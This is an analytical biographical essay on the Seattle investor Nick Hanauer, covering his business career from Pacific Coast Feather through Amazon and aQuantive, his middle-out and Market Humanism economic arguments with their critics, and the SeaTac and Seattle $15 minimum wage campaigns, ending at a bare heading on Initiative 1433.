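# Nick Hanauer: from Amazon investor to advocate of middle-out economics

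## How Hanauer made his money: pillows, Amazon and online advertising

Nick Hanauer (born 1959) is a Seattle entrepreneur and investor who made a fortune from the early internet and has since argued for higher wages and higher taxes on people like himself. His attack on trickle-down economics drew attention because it was unusual coming from someone rich enough to own a plane. In The Ink's *A traitor to his class wants to upend capitalism*, the interviewer asks whether he is an ungrateful class traitor or, given his faith in markets, not enough of one.

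Trickle-down economics is the critics' name for the view that lower taxes and lighter rules for businesses and the rich produce growth that reaches everyone. Hanauer and the writer Eric Liu call their alternative middle-out economics, the view that a secure middle class with money to spend is the cause of growth, not its result. Hanauer was an angel investor in Amazon, meaning that he put his own money into the company at its very start in return for a share of it. He later co-founded a venture capital firm, a business that buys shares in young companies in the hope that a few large successes will pay for the failures. He now spends much of his time on politics through his policy group, Civic Ventures.

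### Pacific Coast Feather

Hanauer's great-grandfather Joseph started a feather-pillow business in Stuttgart in 1884, according to The Seattle Times' *Manufacturer Plucks Profits From Down Products* (1996). The family later fled Nazi Germany, settled in Seattle and bought a different company, Pacific Coast Feather. Hanauer told the columnist Barry Ritholtz, in the radio interview Bloomberg's *Second Avenue Nick Hanauer* (2015), that his grandfather and great-uncle bought it out of bankruptcy in 1940, but The Seattle Times dates the purchase to 1939. Zippia's *Pacific Coast Feather company history timeline*, a compilation of uneven quality, traces the Seattle firm to 1924 and a founder named F.W. Cutler. The "since 1884" in the company's publicity therefore refers to the founding of the German business, not the Seattle one.

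By the mid-1990s Pacific Coast Feather was making 12 million pillows and half a million comforters a year. Its customers included J.C. Penney, Bloomingdale's and Kmart. Revenue reached $102 million in 1995, and the firm employed up to 800 people depending on the season. Revenue later grew to $300 million a year, according to a talk by Hanauer reported in Xconomy's *How To Spot a Breakthrough* (2008). He did not think much of the pillow business, because one bed pillow is much like another and a pillow maker grows mainly by taking customers from its rivals. Technology companies, with their high margins and growing demand, seemed easy to him by comparison.

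Hanauer began working in the business at six or seven and says he ran every machine in the factory. He studied philosophy at the University of Washington, graduating with a degree. In *How Do We Explain Jensen Huang to Our Kids?* (2026), Hanauer recalled working for the firm in the autumn of 1982, just out of college. He later led its sales and marketing. Zippia lists him as chief executive from 2003, but he told Bloomberg that he was never CEO, only co-chairman.

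Hanauer credits his father with teaching him a lesson in those years. Down cost about $30 a pound and crushed feathers about $1, but shoppers could not tell them apart in a new pillow, and retailers did not check. Many competitors cheated, Hanauer says, but his father refused, and over time most of the cheats went out of business.

The family sold the firm to another bedding maker in 2017. Some accounts give 2018, but the buyer, Hollander Sleep Products (2017), announced the completed purchase on 9 June 2017. It did not disclose the price.

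### The Amazon investment

Selling pillows to many kinds of retailers taught Hanauer how each made money. He sorted his customers into wholesale clubs, mass merchandisers, department stores, specialty shops and mail-order catalogues. Each type had its own way of reaching shoppers at a profit, so he tailored what he offered to each, and came to think of himself as selling profit rather than pillows. He also learned how many dollars each kind of shop earned per square foot. When the web arrived in the early 1990s, he could compare it with all of them. He concluded that people would buy online in huge numbers once connections were fast and trustworthy enough, and that many of the department-store chains he supplied were doomed. He gave this account long after Amazon had succeeded, and hindsight may have sharpened it, but he did invest in the idea at the time.

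Hanauer's 2014 essay *The Pitchforks Are Coming... For Us Plutocrats* gives the best-known account of what followed. Two of his friends also saw promise in online shopping: Jeff Tauber, a merchandise manager at Bloomingdale's, and Jeff Bezos, who worked at the New York investment firm D. E. Shaw. Hanauer told both that he wanted to invest in whatever they started, and Bezos called back first. Tauber later opened Cybershop, an online department store, which failed. Hanauer says this was because early internet users would not buy a suit or an expensive household item without seeing it, whereas every copy of a given book is the same.

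Hanauer also lobbied Bezos to set up in Seattle. He concedes that there were better reasons to choose the city than his begging. Microsoft had drawn programmers to the area, and a large book distribution centre was within reach in Oregon. Bezos shipped his belongings from New York to Hanauer's house.

Bezos recalled in 2024 that he held about 60 meetings to find some 20 investors for Amazon (Smith, 2026, *‘I had to take 60 meetings’*). Many of the people he met asked him what the internet was. He told them they had a 70% chance of losing their whole investment, and he now thinks the risk was even higher.

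Accounts differ on how much Amazon's early investors put in. Business Insider's *Jeff Bezos told what may be the best startup investment story ever* quotes Richard Brandt's book *One Click*, in which Bezos first valued the company at $6 million and a Seattle stockbroker, Eric Dillon, talked him down to $5 million. In Brandt's account, Hanauer then invested and twenty others followed, most with around $30,000, and Bezos raised $981,000 in all. Bezos remembers 20 to 22 investors putting in about $50,000 each for roughly 20% of the company.

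The share that $50,000 bought depends on whether the $5 million valuation includes the new money. If it does, the sum is simple:

$50,000 ÷ $5,000,000 = 1%

Bezos's figures of $1 million for 20% suggest that the $5 million valuation included the investors' cash. If it excluded the new money, the company was worth about $5.98 million after the round and $50,000 bought 0.84%. Bezos's description of the stake as a little less than 1% is compatible with both readings. By Brandt's figures, a typical investor who put in $30,000 got about 0.6%. Twenty such investors would have supplied only $600,000, leaving about $381,000 to come from Hanauer and anyone else who invested more.

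How much of that was Hanauer's is uncertain. Pacific Coast's *Guarding Your Rest Since 1884*, a marketing page for the pillow brand, gives a figure, but the page also says the family still owns the company, years after the sale to Hollander, so the figure is unreliable.

Hanauer calls himself Amazon's "first nonfamily investor". The word "nonfamily" matters because Bezos's parents had already invested a large part of their savings. Journalists at Bloomberg, Xconomy and The Ink have all introduced him with the same phrase, but they may have taken it from him, so their repetition adds little support. Brandt's book is better evidence. Brandt writes that Hanauer won commitments from the other investors by making the first investment himself.

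Hanauer advised Amazon's board until 2000, without a formal seat on it. He defines value as the benefit a product delivers divided by its cost, and explains Amazon's early success by arguing that a breakout company offers customers ten to a hundred times the value of the alternatives. The largest bookshops stocked perhaps 100,000 titles. Amazon opened with about a million, a tenfold gain on selection alone, and it also offered discounts and saved customers the drive to a shop.

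Hanauer gives the most weight to Amazon's negative cash conversion cycle, which few people noticed. Amazon's customers paid when they ordered, but Amazon had 60 to 90 days to pay its book suppliers, who could deliver within a day. A shop that buys $1 million of books a month on 60 days' credit has the use of about $2 million of its suppliers' money at any time, and the amount rises with sales. Amazon's growth therefore brought in cash, whereas an ordinary shop needs more cash for stock as it grows.

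Business Insider calculated that an early stake of just under 1% would have been worth $3.5 billion by the time Bezos told the story, if the holder had never sold a share and no later investor had diluted it. That figure is a poor guide to Hanauer's own gain, because he told Bloomberg in 2015 that he no longer held Amazon stock and that he usually backs private companies and sells his shares when they go public, as Amazon did in May 1997.

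### Avenue A and aQuantive

Avenue A Media, which sold for more than any other company Hanauer founded, grew out of the pillow firm's website. Pacific Coast paid other sites a commission for sending it visitors, an arrangement now called an affiliate network. By Hanauer's account, this made the pillow site one of the most visited on the internet for a while. The company had to either shut the network down or turn it into a business, and chose to spin it out as Avenue A. Most accounts date the founding to 1997, though Xconomy gives 1996.

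Hanauer co-founded the company with Mike Galgon and Scott Lipsky and served as chairman. Xconomy's *Cowboys Like Us* (2010) calls him "the founder", but GeekWire's *Q&A* more exactly describes him as a co-founder and one of the earliest investors.

The first plan, to expand the affiliate network, failed, but an advertising agency with its own technology succeeded. Avenue A placed a client's adverts on many different websites, measured which ones brought results, and moved the client's spending towards those. Newspaper and television advertisers had no comparable way to trace a sale to a particular advert. The company later changed its name to aQuantive. Hanauer remembers that by the time of the sale, annual revenue was approaching $750 million and growing at about 50% a year, with some $150 million in cash flow.

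The sale of aQuantive came about after Google agreed in 2007 to buy DoubleClick, a better-known advertising company, for about $3 billion. Hanauer and his colleagues thought aQuantive was worth twice as much, and Google's rivals were suddenly anxious to own something similar. Yahoo and two advertising groups were also interested, he says, but Microsoft bid highest. Microsoft announced the purchase, its largest acquisition to that point, in May and completed it in August, for about $6.4 billion in cash by Hanauer's figure.

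In July 2012 Microsoft took a $6.2 billion write-down, mostly on aQuantive, cutting the value of the business in its accounts by nearly everything it had paid. GeekWire published a post-mortem with a headline about how Microsoft had "squandered" the purchase. Hanauer says Microsoft destroyed the business within eighteen months by forcing it into the larger company, when it should have left aQuantive's managers in charge of a separate unit. He is not a neutral judge, since he had chaired aQuantive. The sellers had taken cash, so the loss fell on Microsoft and its shareholders.

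### Gear.com, Second Avenue Partners and the failures

Hanauer also founded gear.com in the late 1990s to sell surplus sports equipment. Last year's tennis racket plays as well as this year's, so the company could buy old stock at 20 cents on the dollar and resell it at 50. Customers were hard to find. As Hanauer remembers it, about one in ten American consumers was then online, and only one in ten of those would buy anything there, or about one in a hundred overall. Amazon invested in gear.com, and the discount retailer Overstock.com eventually bought it. In 2015 Hanauer could not recall the sale price, but he remembered buying his first aeroplane with the proceeds.

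In February 2000 he co-founded Second Avenue Partners, a Seattle venture capital firm, with Pete Higgins and Mike Slade, both early Microsoft executives. The three partners invest only their own money. Most venture firms raise funds from outsiders, such as pension schemes and insurers, and have to persuade these investors that the firm has expertise in a particular field. Hanauer says that investing their own money lets the partners wait longer for a return and back whatever interests them.

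Hanauer did not start most of the companies that appear in his biography. On Nick Hanauer's website's *Business* page there are 44 names under the heading of companies he "founded or invested in", with no line between the two. Avenue A and gear.com belong among those he founded, as does a nightclub he started in his twenties. The better-known names below are ones he only funded:

- Insitu, a maker of small drones in Bingen, Washington. Its engineers first meant to help fishermen find tuna without helicopters. After the attacks of September 2001 the military became the obvious customer, and Boeing bought the company in 2008 for about $400 million.
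- Market Leader, formerly HouseValues, which sold estate agents the names of likely buyers and sellers. Trulia, a property website, bought it in 2013 for $350 million.
- Newsvine, a social news site that went to MSNBC.com in 2007.
- Juno Therapeutics, a Seattle developer of cancer treatments, which Celgene bought for $9 billion. Nick Hanauer's website gives 2019 as the year, but Celgene completed the purchase in March 2018.

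These prices were for whole companies, so they don't show how much Hanauer earned. Neither does the "tens of billions of dollars" in aggregate market value cited on his website, which is what the companies were worth to all their shareholders.

Hanauer's website gives less space to his failures, but he has talked cheerfully about at least one of them. In 1999 or 2000 he and his partners put $400,000 into Agillion, an internet company whose smooth-talking founder had pitched them by phone from a private jet. They lost the money almost immediately. Hanauer told Xconomy a decade later that his partners called Agillion "a gillion ways to lose money" and that he still could not say what the business was.

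### Hanauer on luck

In the pitchforks essay, Hanauer says he was a mediocre student and cannot write code, but credits himself with a tolerance for risk and a sense of where things are heading. He told Bloomberg that extraordinary success takes both extraordinary skill and extraordinary luck, and that for every very rich and talented person there is an equally talented one who was less lucky. He had already admitted in 2008 that he never expected Amazon to become so big.

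Hanauer's story of the two Jeffs, Bezos and Tauber, is persuasive evidence that he was lucky with Amazon. He had learned from years of studying retailers that online shops would win, but not which one. Tauber, who had a senior job at what Hanauer calls the country's leading retailer, looked at least as good a bet as Bezos, who came from an investment firm. The argument for luck is weaker for aQuantive, which Hanauer helped to build over a decade, although its sale price also depended partly on Google's timing.

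In 2010 Hanauer compared the economy to a garden and the rich to dandelions, which flourish because of where the gardener has let them grow and not because they deserve to, Xconomy reported. He made the same point in 2014, writing that if he and his wealthy readers had been born in Somalia or the Congo, they would be selling fruit at the side of a dirt road. Those countries have good entrepreneurs too, he argued, but fruit is all their customers can afford.

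## Middle-out economics: the argument and the objections

### The books with Eric Liu

Hanauer's political writing began with patriotism rather than economics. In 2007 he and Eric Liu, a former speechwriter for President Bill Clinton, published *The True Patriot*, a short book in the style of an old political pamphlet. They argued that progressives had let conservatives claim patriotism for themselves, and that a patriot puts the common good ahead of private gain.

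*The Gardens of Democracy* (2011) supplied the economic reasoning. Liu and Hanauer contrast two views of society, "machinebrain" and "gardenbrain". People who see the economy as a machine expect it to correct itself, so they want government to leave it alone. Liu and Hanauer see it as an ecosystem that thrives only if someone tends it. A gardener sows, feeds and weeds, and without that work a few vigorous plants take over. Feeding means spending on schools, for example, and weeding means stopping wealth and power from becoming concentrated. They also argue that self-interest, properly understood, includes other people's prosperity, because a business needs neighbours who can afford its goods.

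Comparing the economy to a garden does not establish how much government intervention it needs. The free-market economist Friedrich Hayek, who wanted far less government than Hanauer does, also used the comparison. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he likened a good liberal to a gardener who creates the conditions for a plant to grow.

President Barack Obama spoke of growing the economy from the middle out in his 2012 campaign, and Joe Biden often repeated the phrase "from the bottom up and the middle out" as president. Hanauer complained in 2014 that Obama had called for a higher minimum wage without arguing that a stronger middle class would speed up growth. He wrote that Republicans talked about growth while Democrats talked about fairness, and that the Democrats lost every time. Hanauer wants to win the argument about growth, so his case depends on the claim that a stronger middle class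 causes it.

### The feedback loop

Hanauer's argument runs in a circle:

1. Workers earn more.
2. They spend most of the extra money, because they have wants they could not afford before.
3. Firms gain customers.
4. Firms hire people to serve those customers, and compete for them with better products. The new employees have wages to spend, and the circle starts again.

He concludes that middle-class customers are the real job creators, and that business owners hire only when customers give them a reason to. The rich cannot replace the middle class because they are too few and buy too little. Hanauer wrote in 2014 that he earned about 1,000 times the median American income, but his family had bought three cars over the past few years, not 3,000. He bought a few pairs of trousers a year, like most men, and saved the rest of his money.

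A made-up example shows how the effect works. Suppose a rich household spends 40 cents of each extra dollar and a middle-income household spends 80. Moving $1,000 from the first to the second changes total spending by:

(0.80 − 0.40) × $1,000 = $400

The shops that receive the $400 pay it to staff and suppliers, who spend part of it in turn, so the final effect can be larger.

Hanauer's car example overstates the difference because it counts items rather than dollars. In the same essay, he mentions his several homes, his plane and his very large yacht, and the people who build yachts also earn wages. The economist Jared Bernstein, a friend of Hanauer's, chaired Biden's Council of Economic Advisers. In *Capitalism’s Failure to Deliver and the Rise of Pitchfork Economics* (2026), he accepts that people on middle and low incomes spend much of any extra dollar, and that consumer spending makes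 up 70% of the US economy. But he adds that the rich seem to spend extra dollars freely too, and that their stock-market gains are a significant part of current growth.

The loop also works poorly for a single firm, because a firm that raises wages alone pays the whole cost while its workers spend most of the money elsewhere. Hanauer's model employer is Henry Ford, who raised pay to $5 a day. Hanauer says Ford did this so that his workers could afford his cars. But Hanauer also recognizes the problem with raising wages alone, and writes of business people that "we love our customers rich and our employees poor". He says Walmart should not volunteer to pay more than its competitors, and wants the law to make all retailers pay more at once. The campaign for a $15 minimum wage came out of this reasoning.

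### The TED dispute

Hanauer presented the argument at a TED conference on 1 March 2012. TED publishes many of its talks online but did not publish this one, and in May the magazine *National Journal* reported this. TED's curator, Chris Anderson, replied that the talk was explicitly partisan, that the audience had given it mediocre ratings, and that Hanauer seemed to rule out entrepreneurs' initiative as a root cause of jobs. Critics noted that TED had published talks by politicians such as Al Gore and David Cameron. Hanauer partly defended Anderson. In August 2014 TED published a longer talk by Hanauer on a similar theme, and the two men made up.

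Anderson's point about initiative is fair. No shopper in 1994 was asking for Amazon, and Bezos had to think of it before customers' money could make it grow.

### Savings, slumps and long-run growth

Hanauer says the money he saves "doesn't do the country much good". That is too strong, because savings can finance investment. A bank lends deposits to a firm that wants a new factory, and the firm spends the money on builders and machines. Amazon itself started with cash from some twenty people who could spare it, including Hanauer.

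His argument is stronger in a slump. Few firms will borrow to build a second factory while the first stands half empty, so extra saving lowers sales without raising investment. John Maynard Keynes made this argument in the 1930s, and it fit the United States in 2012, when unemployment was high. At full employment, extra spending instead pushes up prices or draws workers and materials away from investment. Bernstein lists inflation from pushing an economy past its capacity among the trade-offs that policymakers cannot ignore.

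Demand also explains slumps better than it explains growth over decades. If unemployment falls from 10% to 5%, about 5.6% more people are at work, but that gain happens only once. If output per worker rises by 2% a year, it doubles in 35 years. That growth comes from skills, equipment and new ideas, which higher demand does not automatically produce.

Hanauer replies that including more people in the economy drives innovation as well as demand. *Market Humanism*, a May 2026 essay he wrote with the Oxford professor Eric Beinhocker, argues that an economy that shuts people out loses their ideas and work along with their spending. A broad middle class puts more people to work solving problems and gives anyone who succeeds a large market to sell to. In an interview for The New Republic's *What if Everything We Know About the Economy Is Dead Wrong?*, Hanauer credited Keynes with the common-sense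 point that someone must have money to buy the goods, but said Keynes lacked a modern understanding of where innovation comes from.

This answers the long-run objection better than the spending loop does, and it has some support. Bernstein recalls that much of the research found that high inequality modestly harmed growth because it led to too little investment in people and in public goods such as schools, though he says he may not be up to date. But the finding supports spending on education and health more directly than it supports higher pay, because a country could raise wages and still neglect its schools.

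The statistics in Hanauer and Beinhocker's essay are more useful as evidence against trickle-down economics than for middle-out economics. Hanauer and Beinhocker cite charts by Bernstein, covering nearly seven decades, in which cuts to the top tax rate were not followed by any of the benefits their supporters predicted. The charts are evidence against the claim that tax cuts for the rich produce growth, but they don't prove that growth starts with the middle class. Hanauer and Beinhocker also note that US economic growth averaged 3.8% a year from 1947 to 1970 and 2.6% from the 1980s onward, but much else changed between those periods, including how fast the workforce grew.

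The essay's comparison of presidents has a similar weakness. The economists Alan Blinder and Mark Watson found that the economy grew by 4.3% a year under Democrats and 2.5% under Republicans between 1945 and 2013. But they traced much of the gap to oil shocks, productivity and conditions abroad, and did not find that government budgets or interest rates explained it.

### The pitchforks essay

In his pitchforks essay, which Politico published in 2014, Hanauer warned his "fellow zillionaires" that unless policy changed, the middle class would disappear and the country would come to resemble France before its revolution. He wrote that the share of national income going to the richest 1% of Americans had risen from about 8% in 1980 to about 20%, while the share going to the poorer half had fallen from 18% to 12%. He did not object to inequality as such, and thought some of it was intrinsic to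 any capitalist economy that works well.

He then claimed that every highly unequal society in history ends in a police state or an uprising. "There are no counterexamples", he wrote. Botswana is a counterexample, since its incomes are among the most unequal in the world, yet it has held regular elections since independence in 1966. In 2024 voters removed the party that had governed throughout, and the president conceded. The United States of the 1920s is another, since it was about as unequal as in 2014 and the New Deal followed, not a revolution. Hanauer himself cites Franklin Roosevelt's reforms as the way to prevent an uprising.

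The claim is also hard to test. Hanauer sets no level at which a society becomes "highly unequal" and no date by which the revolt must come, so a defender can always say it is still coming. If riots count as an uprising, fairly equal countries have them too, as France did in 2018. These cases would not refute a milder claim, that extreme inequality makes unrest and authoritarian rule more likely.

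Hanauer and Beinhocker later described a wider pattern in a talk at Oxford. According to the International Environment Forum's summary, *Market Humanism* (2026), they said that markets tend to produce high inequality, which war, revolution, state failure or deadly pandemics then reduce.

### The RAND estimate

Hanauer relies on a study by the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, to measure the middle class's losses. In *Trends in Income From 1975 to 2018*, Price and Edwards (2020) estimated what Americans outside the top tenth would have earned if their incomes had kept pace with the economy. In the first two decades after the Second World War, incomes at every level grew roughly as fast as output per person. From about 1975, most incomes grew more slowly than output per person. The Fair Work Center, a workers' rights organisation in Seattle, paid for the study.

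Price and Edwards found that this bottom 90% would have had $2.5 trillion more taxable income in 2018, or 67% more than they received. The gaps for every year since 1975 added up to $47 trillion. One more year at the same rate brings the total to about $50 trillion, the figure that Common Dreams (2020) reported and that Hanauer and the union leader David Rolf used in an article for *Time*.

The table draws on RAND's *A New Approach to Measuring Income Inequality Over Recent Decades*. It shows income growth for full-time workers aged 25 to 54 as a percentage of the economy's growth. A worker at the 75th percentile earns more than three-quarters of the group.

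| Position in the income distribution | Income growth as a share of economic growth |
|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 15.2% |
| 50th percentile (the median) | 16.0% |
| 75th percentile | 33.8% |
| 90th percentile | 61.5% |
| 95th percentile | 93.5% |
| 99th percentile | 166.3% |
| Average of the top 1% | 321.1% |

Even workers at the 95th percentile did not quite keep up. For the median worker the gap was very large. Output per person grew by 118% after inflation over the period, according to Senator Bernie Sanders's office, in *Nearly $80 Trillion Redistributed from the Bottom 90% to the Top 1%*. The median worker got 16% of that, a rise of about 19%. Common Dreams gives the median full-time salary as about $50,000, so the comparison works out as follows:

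$50,000 ÷ 1.19 ≈ $42,000 (the 1975 salary in today's money)

$42,000 × 2.18 ≈ $92,000 (the salary if it had kept pace)

In February 2025 Price extended the estimate to 2023. The total rose to $79 trillion, with a gap of $3.9 trillion in 2023 alone, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Measuring the Income Gap from 1975 to 2023*. The increase came from the extra years, growing inequality and inflation, which Truthout estimates added about $10 trillion.

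Politicians and campaigners often describe the gap as a transfer. Sanders's office says the money was "redistributed" from the bottom 90% to the top 1%. Hanauer (2026), in *American Voters Demand a New Economic Deal*, blames neoliberal policies for inequality that has "stripped" nearly $80 trillion from paychecks. The blurb for *The $79 Trillion Price of Inequality with Carter Price*, an episode of Hanauer's podcast Pitchfork Economics, more carefully describes it as money that could have gone to the bottom 90% but didn't.

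Price and Edwards measured how far incomes fell behind, but they say they do not try to choose among the explanations other researchers have offered, such as technology, the decline of trade unions and globalisation. Their comparison takes the economy's actual growth as given, so it cannot show whether a more equal country would have grown faster, as Hanauer believes, or more slowly, as his opponents believe. Because they counted taxable income, they left out benefits such as employers' health insurance, which have become a larger part of pay. A broader measure would probably show a smaller gap.

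Evidence on causes has to come from other sources. Hanauer and Beinhocker cite a 2026 study from the National Bureau of Economic Research that attributes about a third of the slowdown in wage growth to employers' increased power to hold pay down. Employers have this power, for instance, when workers have few firms to choose from or have signed contracts that bar them from joining a rival. The finding supports part of Hanauer's story, but about two-thirds of the slowdown would be due to other causes.

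### Market Humanism

Hanauer's latest project, Market Humanism, reaches well beyond the middle class. He and Beinhocker propose it as a replacement for what he calls neoliberalism, the market-first economic thinking that he says has guided both US parties for about fifty years. Its standard for markets is how well they serve human needs. The two launched a free booklet on it in Oxford on 5 March 2026 (INET Oxford, 2026). Hanauer told The New Republic that they had a 500-page manuscript for a full book but hurried out the shorter version because "the world is on fire".

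*Markets Built for Humans* (Beinhocker and Hanauer, 2026) starts from the premise that the purpose of an economy is human flourishing. It defines prosperity as the stock of solutions to human problems that a society has built up, a definition Beinhocker and Hanauer had already used in *Redefining capitalism* (2014). By this definition, an antibiotic adds to prosperity because it cures infections, whatever its price. An addictive product may sell well and raise GDP, the usual measure of a country's output, while creating more problems than it solves.

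According to this argument, people solve hard problems by cooperating, and they cooperate on a large scale only where they trust one another and think the rules are fair. Firms compete to organise that cooperation best. Middle-out economics becomes part of this larger theory. The middle class still supplies customers, but fairness also matters because cooperation depends on it.

The other large addition is an account of why markets left alone concentrate wealth. Hanauer and Beinhocker illustrate it with Monopoly, in which all players start with the same money, yet one always ends up with nearly everything. A few lucky rolls let a player buy property, and the rent from it buys more. More schooling for the players would not change the result. Hanauer and Beinhocker conclude that large middle classes have always needed deliberate support from unions, labour laws and progressive taxes. The game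 demonstrates well that extreme inequality can arise without any difference in skill, but it is little evidence of how much real inequality arises that way. The two men themselves attribute perhaps half of economic success to talent and hard work.

The weak point of the theory is measurement, because someone has to decide whether a social network or a new drug solves more problems than it creates. Prices are a poor guide to what is good for people, but they at least come from what buyers will pay. Beinhocker and Hanauer suggest measures of wellbeing and quality of life, and want democracies to make the final judgement, which leaves the hard choices to politics. Progressives already support most of the policies they draw from the theory, such as higher minimum wages, stronger competition law and universal healthcare.

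Those policies overlap with the programme of democratic socialists, but when The New Republic asked Hanauer whether socialism and democratic socialism were insufficient responses to neoliberalism's failures, he said "definitely", and that economics needed stripping "down to the studs". He did not go on to criticise any particular socialist policy. He thinks the underlying theory needs replacing, and he wants the replacement to keep markets. He has called well-managed capitalism the greatest social technology ever invented for creating prosperity. In a September note, Hanauer (2026) defended the voters who back democratic socialists, arguing that they had judged neoliberalism's effects on their lives accurately and would keep rejecting it until capitalists offered a market solution that worked. In November he praised winning Democratic candidates for an economic philosophy far closer to that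 of Sanders, a democratic socialist, than the average Democrat's had been ten years earlier.

Bernstein, an economist on Hanauer's side, responded in September 2026. He agreed that there is little trade-off between equality and growth, which he called the big trade-off. But he objected to an article in *The Wall Street Journal* in which Hanauer dismissed the "scarcity-constrained, big-tradeoff version" of capitalism as something voters would no longer support. Bernstein wrote that resources really are scarce and that telling voters otherwise is part of the problem. He argued that a government can set the minimum wage too high, that heavy taxes on capital will discourage some investment, and that running deficits of 6% of GDP in good times is wasteful and unsustainable. He thought Hanauer and Beinhocker would probably accept most of this, and that the United States was far from most of these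 limits.

Hanauer and Beinhocker write that the trade-off between equity and efficiency "dissolves", but Bernstein's examples show why it does not dissolve entirely. Even if a fairer economy grows faster overall, a particular tax or wage law can still do more harm than good.

A harsher verdict came in October from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Dorn (2026), in *The Market Humanism Paradigm*, credits Beinhocker and Hanauer with praising markets' power to create wealth and innovation, but thinks their case for an activist state overshadows this praise and would harm a free society. He calls their argument a strawman, an attack on a weaker position than their opponents hold. Their treatment of Hayek gives the charge some support. They list him among neoliberalism's main thinkers, but then try to correct neoliberalism by describing markets as systems of discovery in which prices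 carry information. Hayek had argued both points himself, in 1945 and 1968.

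## The campaign for a $15 minimum wage and what the laws did

### The Bloomberg article

In June 2013 Hanauer called for the federal minimum wage to rise from $7.25 an hour to $15. President Obama had asked for $9 that February. In *The Capitalist’s case for a $15 minimum wage*, an article for Bloomberg, Hanauer (2013) wrote that he saw low-paid workers as customers to cultivate rather than as a cost. He calculated that the minimum would be $21.72 if it had kept pace with productivity since 1968. He also argued that low wages forced taxpayers to subsidise Walmart, because many people on the minimum wage need food stamps or other public help.

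Hanauer said a $15 minimum would inject about $450 billion a year into the economy. But that money has to come from employers, their shareholders or their customers, who would have spent some of it. If they would have spent 40 cents of each dollar and the workers spend 80 cents, the initial increase in spending is $180 billion.

He also cited the economists David Card and Alan Krueger as showing that a higher minimum wage increases employment. In their best-known study, they compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which raised its minimum in 1992, with restaurants in neighbouring Pennsylvania and found no sign of job losses. That does not establish that higher minimums generally create jobs. Hanauer added that employers could outsource or automate almost none of these low-wage jobs. Fast-food chains have since automated some of their cashiers' work with ordering screens.

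Hanauer claims credit for choosing $15 and using it to challenge trickle-down economics. "It was my idea", he says in Seattle Met's *What Do We Want? $15! When Do We Want It?* (2014). But fast-food workers in New York had gone on strike for $15 in late 2012, in a campaign designed by the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) and other labour groups. They chose $15 partly because it was a round number, according to Houser's *Combat and Collaboration in Seattle’s Historic Minimum Wage Debate*. Seattle workers joined the strikes on 30 May 2013, about three weeks before Hanauer's article. One of them, 21-year-old Caroline Durocher, walked out of a Taco Bell and lost her job shortly afterwards, according to Blankinship's *Push in Seattle for $15 minimum wage*.

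Hanauer has a better claim to credit for the economic argument. David Rolf, the SEIU's leader in Seattle and later his co-author on a proposal for portable job benefits, helped him write the Bloomberg article. That spring the two had also persuaded the Democracy Alliance, a group of rich liberal donors, to make the minimum wage a priority. Rolf later recalled, in the Aspen Institute's *Thinking Bigger in Local Minimum Wage Campaigns*, that supporters of every kind kept repeating the "middle out" argument.

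### SeaTac

SeaTac is a small city south of Seattle that surrounds the region's main airport. Airlines there had contracted out baggage handling, cabin cleaning and other work to companies that paid less. The workers tried and failed to form a union and to win concessions from Alaska Airlines, the dominant carrier. Unions then put Proposition 1 on the city's ballot. It set a $15 minimum wage and required paid sick leave for workers at large transport and hospitality employers in and around the airport. Washington's minimum wage was then $9.19, the highest of any state, according to PBS NewsHour's *$15 minimum wage wins in Seattle suburb by 77 votes* (2013).

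SeaTac voters approved a $15 minimum wage in November 2013 by 77 votes out of 6,003, and a hand recount confirmed the result (KNKX, *Recount confirms SeaTac voters approved $15 minimum wage*). Alaska Airlines and the state restaurant association sued. Many airport workers had to wait for the new wage until August 2015, when the state Supreme Court ruled that the law covered them too.

Airport workers had been organising long before the SeaTac drive, which some profiles credit Hanauer and Rolf with starting. The two sides spent $2.2 million between them. Seattle Met puts the SEIU's spending at $400,000 and Hanauer's contribution at "more than 10 grand". Rolf also staffed the campaign with union organisers, so the union did far more than Hanauer to win it.

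### The Seattle ordinance

On the same day, Seattle elected a new mayor, Ed Murray, who had promised a $15 minimum wage. In December he announced a committee of business, labour and non-profit leaders to work out how to introduce it. Rolf was co-chair, and the members included Hanauer, Eric Liu and Kshama Sawant, a socialist economics teacher who had just won a city council seat on a promise of $15. Sawant launched 15 Now, a group that threatened to put an immediate rise to $15 on the ballot if the committee's plan was too weak.

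The main dispute was whether employers could count tips and health benefits towards the $15. Businesses wanted this, and the unions refused. The compromise let small employers count them for some years and then phased the allowance out. Hanauer says Rolf thought of the phase-out, and that he and Liu wrote it up in early April 2014 as "Nick and Eric's Nobody's Happy Proposal". Maud Daudon, head of the Chamber of Commerce, broke the deadlock on 14 April by sketching the two timetables on a whiteboard. Hanauer was not among the seven people who negotiated the final terms, but he telephoned the business members from his yacht in the Caribbean to lecture them on the plight of minimum-wage workers.

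On 30 April, 21 of the 24 committee members voted for the plan. Daudon abstained, and the two votes against came from a business owner who wanted a weaker plan and from Sawant, who wanted a stronger one. The council passed the ordinance 9–0 on 2 June, with Sawant in favour, and Murray signed it the next day.

The ordinance treated an employer as large if it had more than 500 workers, counting all of a chain's branches and franchises. The table shows the minimum hourly wage for each kind of employer, taken from the schedule in Jardim, Long and colleagues (2022).

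| Start date | Large, no health benefits | Large, with health benefits | Small, no tips or benefits | Small, with tips or benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | $11.00 | $11.00 | $11.00 | $10.00 |
| January 2016 | $13.00 | $12.50 | $12.00 | $10.50 |
| January 2017 | $15.00 | $13.50 | $13.00 | $11.00 |
| January 2018 | $15.45 | $15.00 | $14.00 | $11.50 |
| January 2019 | $16.00 | $16.00 | $15.00 | $12.00 |
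| January 2020 | $16.39 | $16.39 | $15.75 | $13.50 |

The minimum wage for small employers whose workers received tips or benefits reached $15 in 2021 and had to match everyone else's by 2025. The minimum also rises with inflation. In 2014 the city expected it to reach $18.13 by 2025, but prices rose faster than forecast and it reached $20.76. In 2026 it is $21.30 for employers of every size.

Seattle would probably have adopted $15 without Hanauer. The mayor had promised it, 68% of likely voters supported it in his pollster's survey, and business leaders feared that Sawant would otherwise win a ballot measure that Hanauer himself called "far more draconian". Sawant also needed the unions, because 15 Now had volunteers but little money for a ballot campaign. Hanauer's contribution was to give politicians an economic case for the law. In *My statement at Mayor's minimum wage press conference*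 (2014), published by the Seattle City Council, a council member quoted *The Gardens of Democracy* and promised that the higher wage would create jobs.

### Initiative 1433

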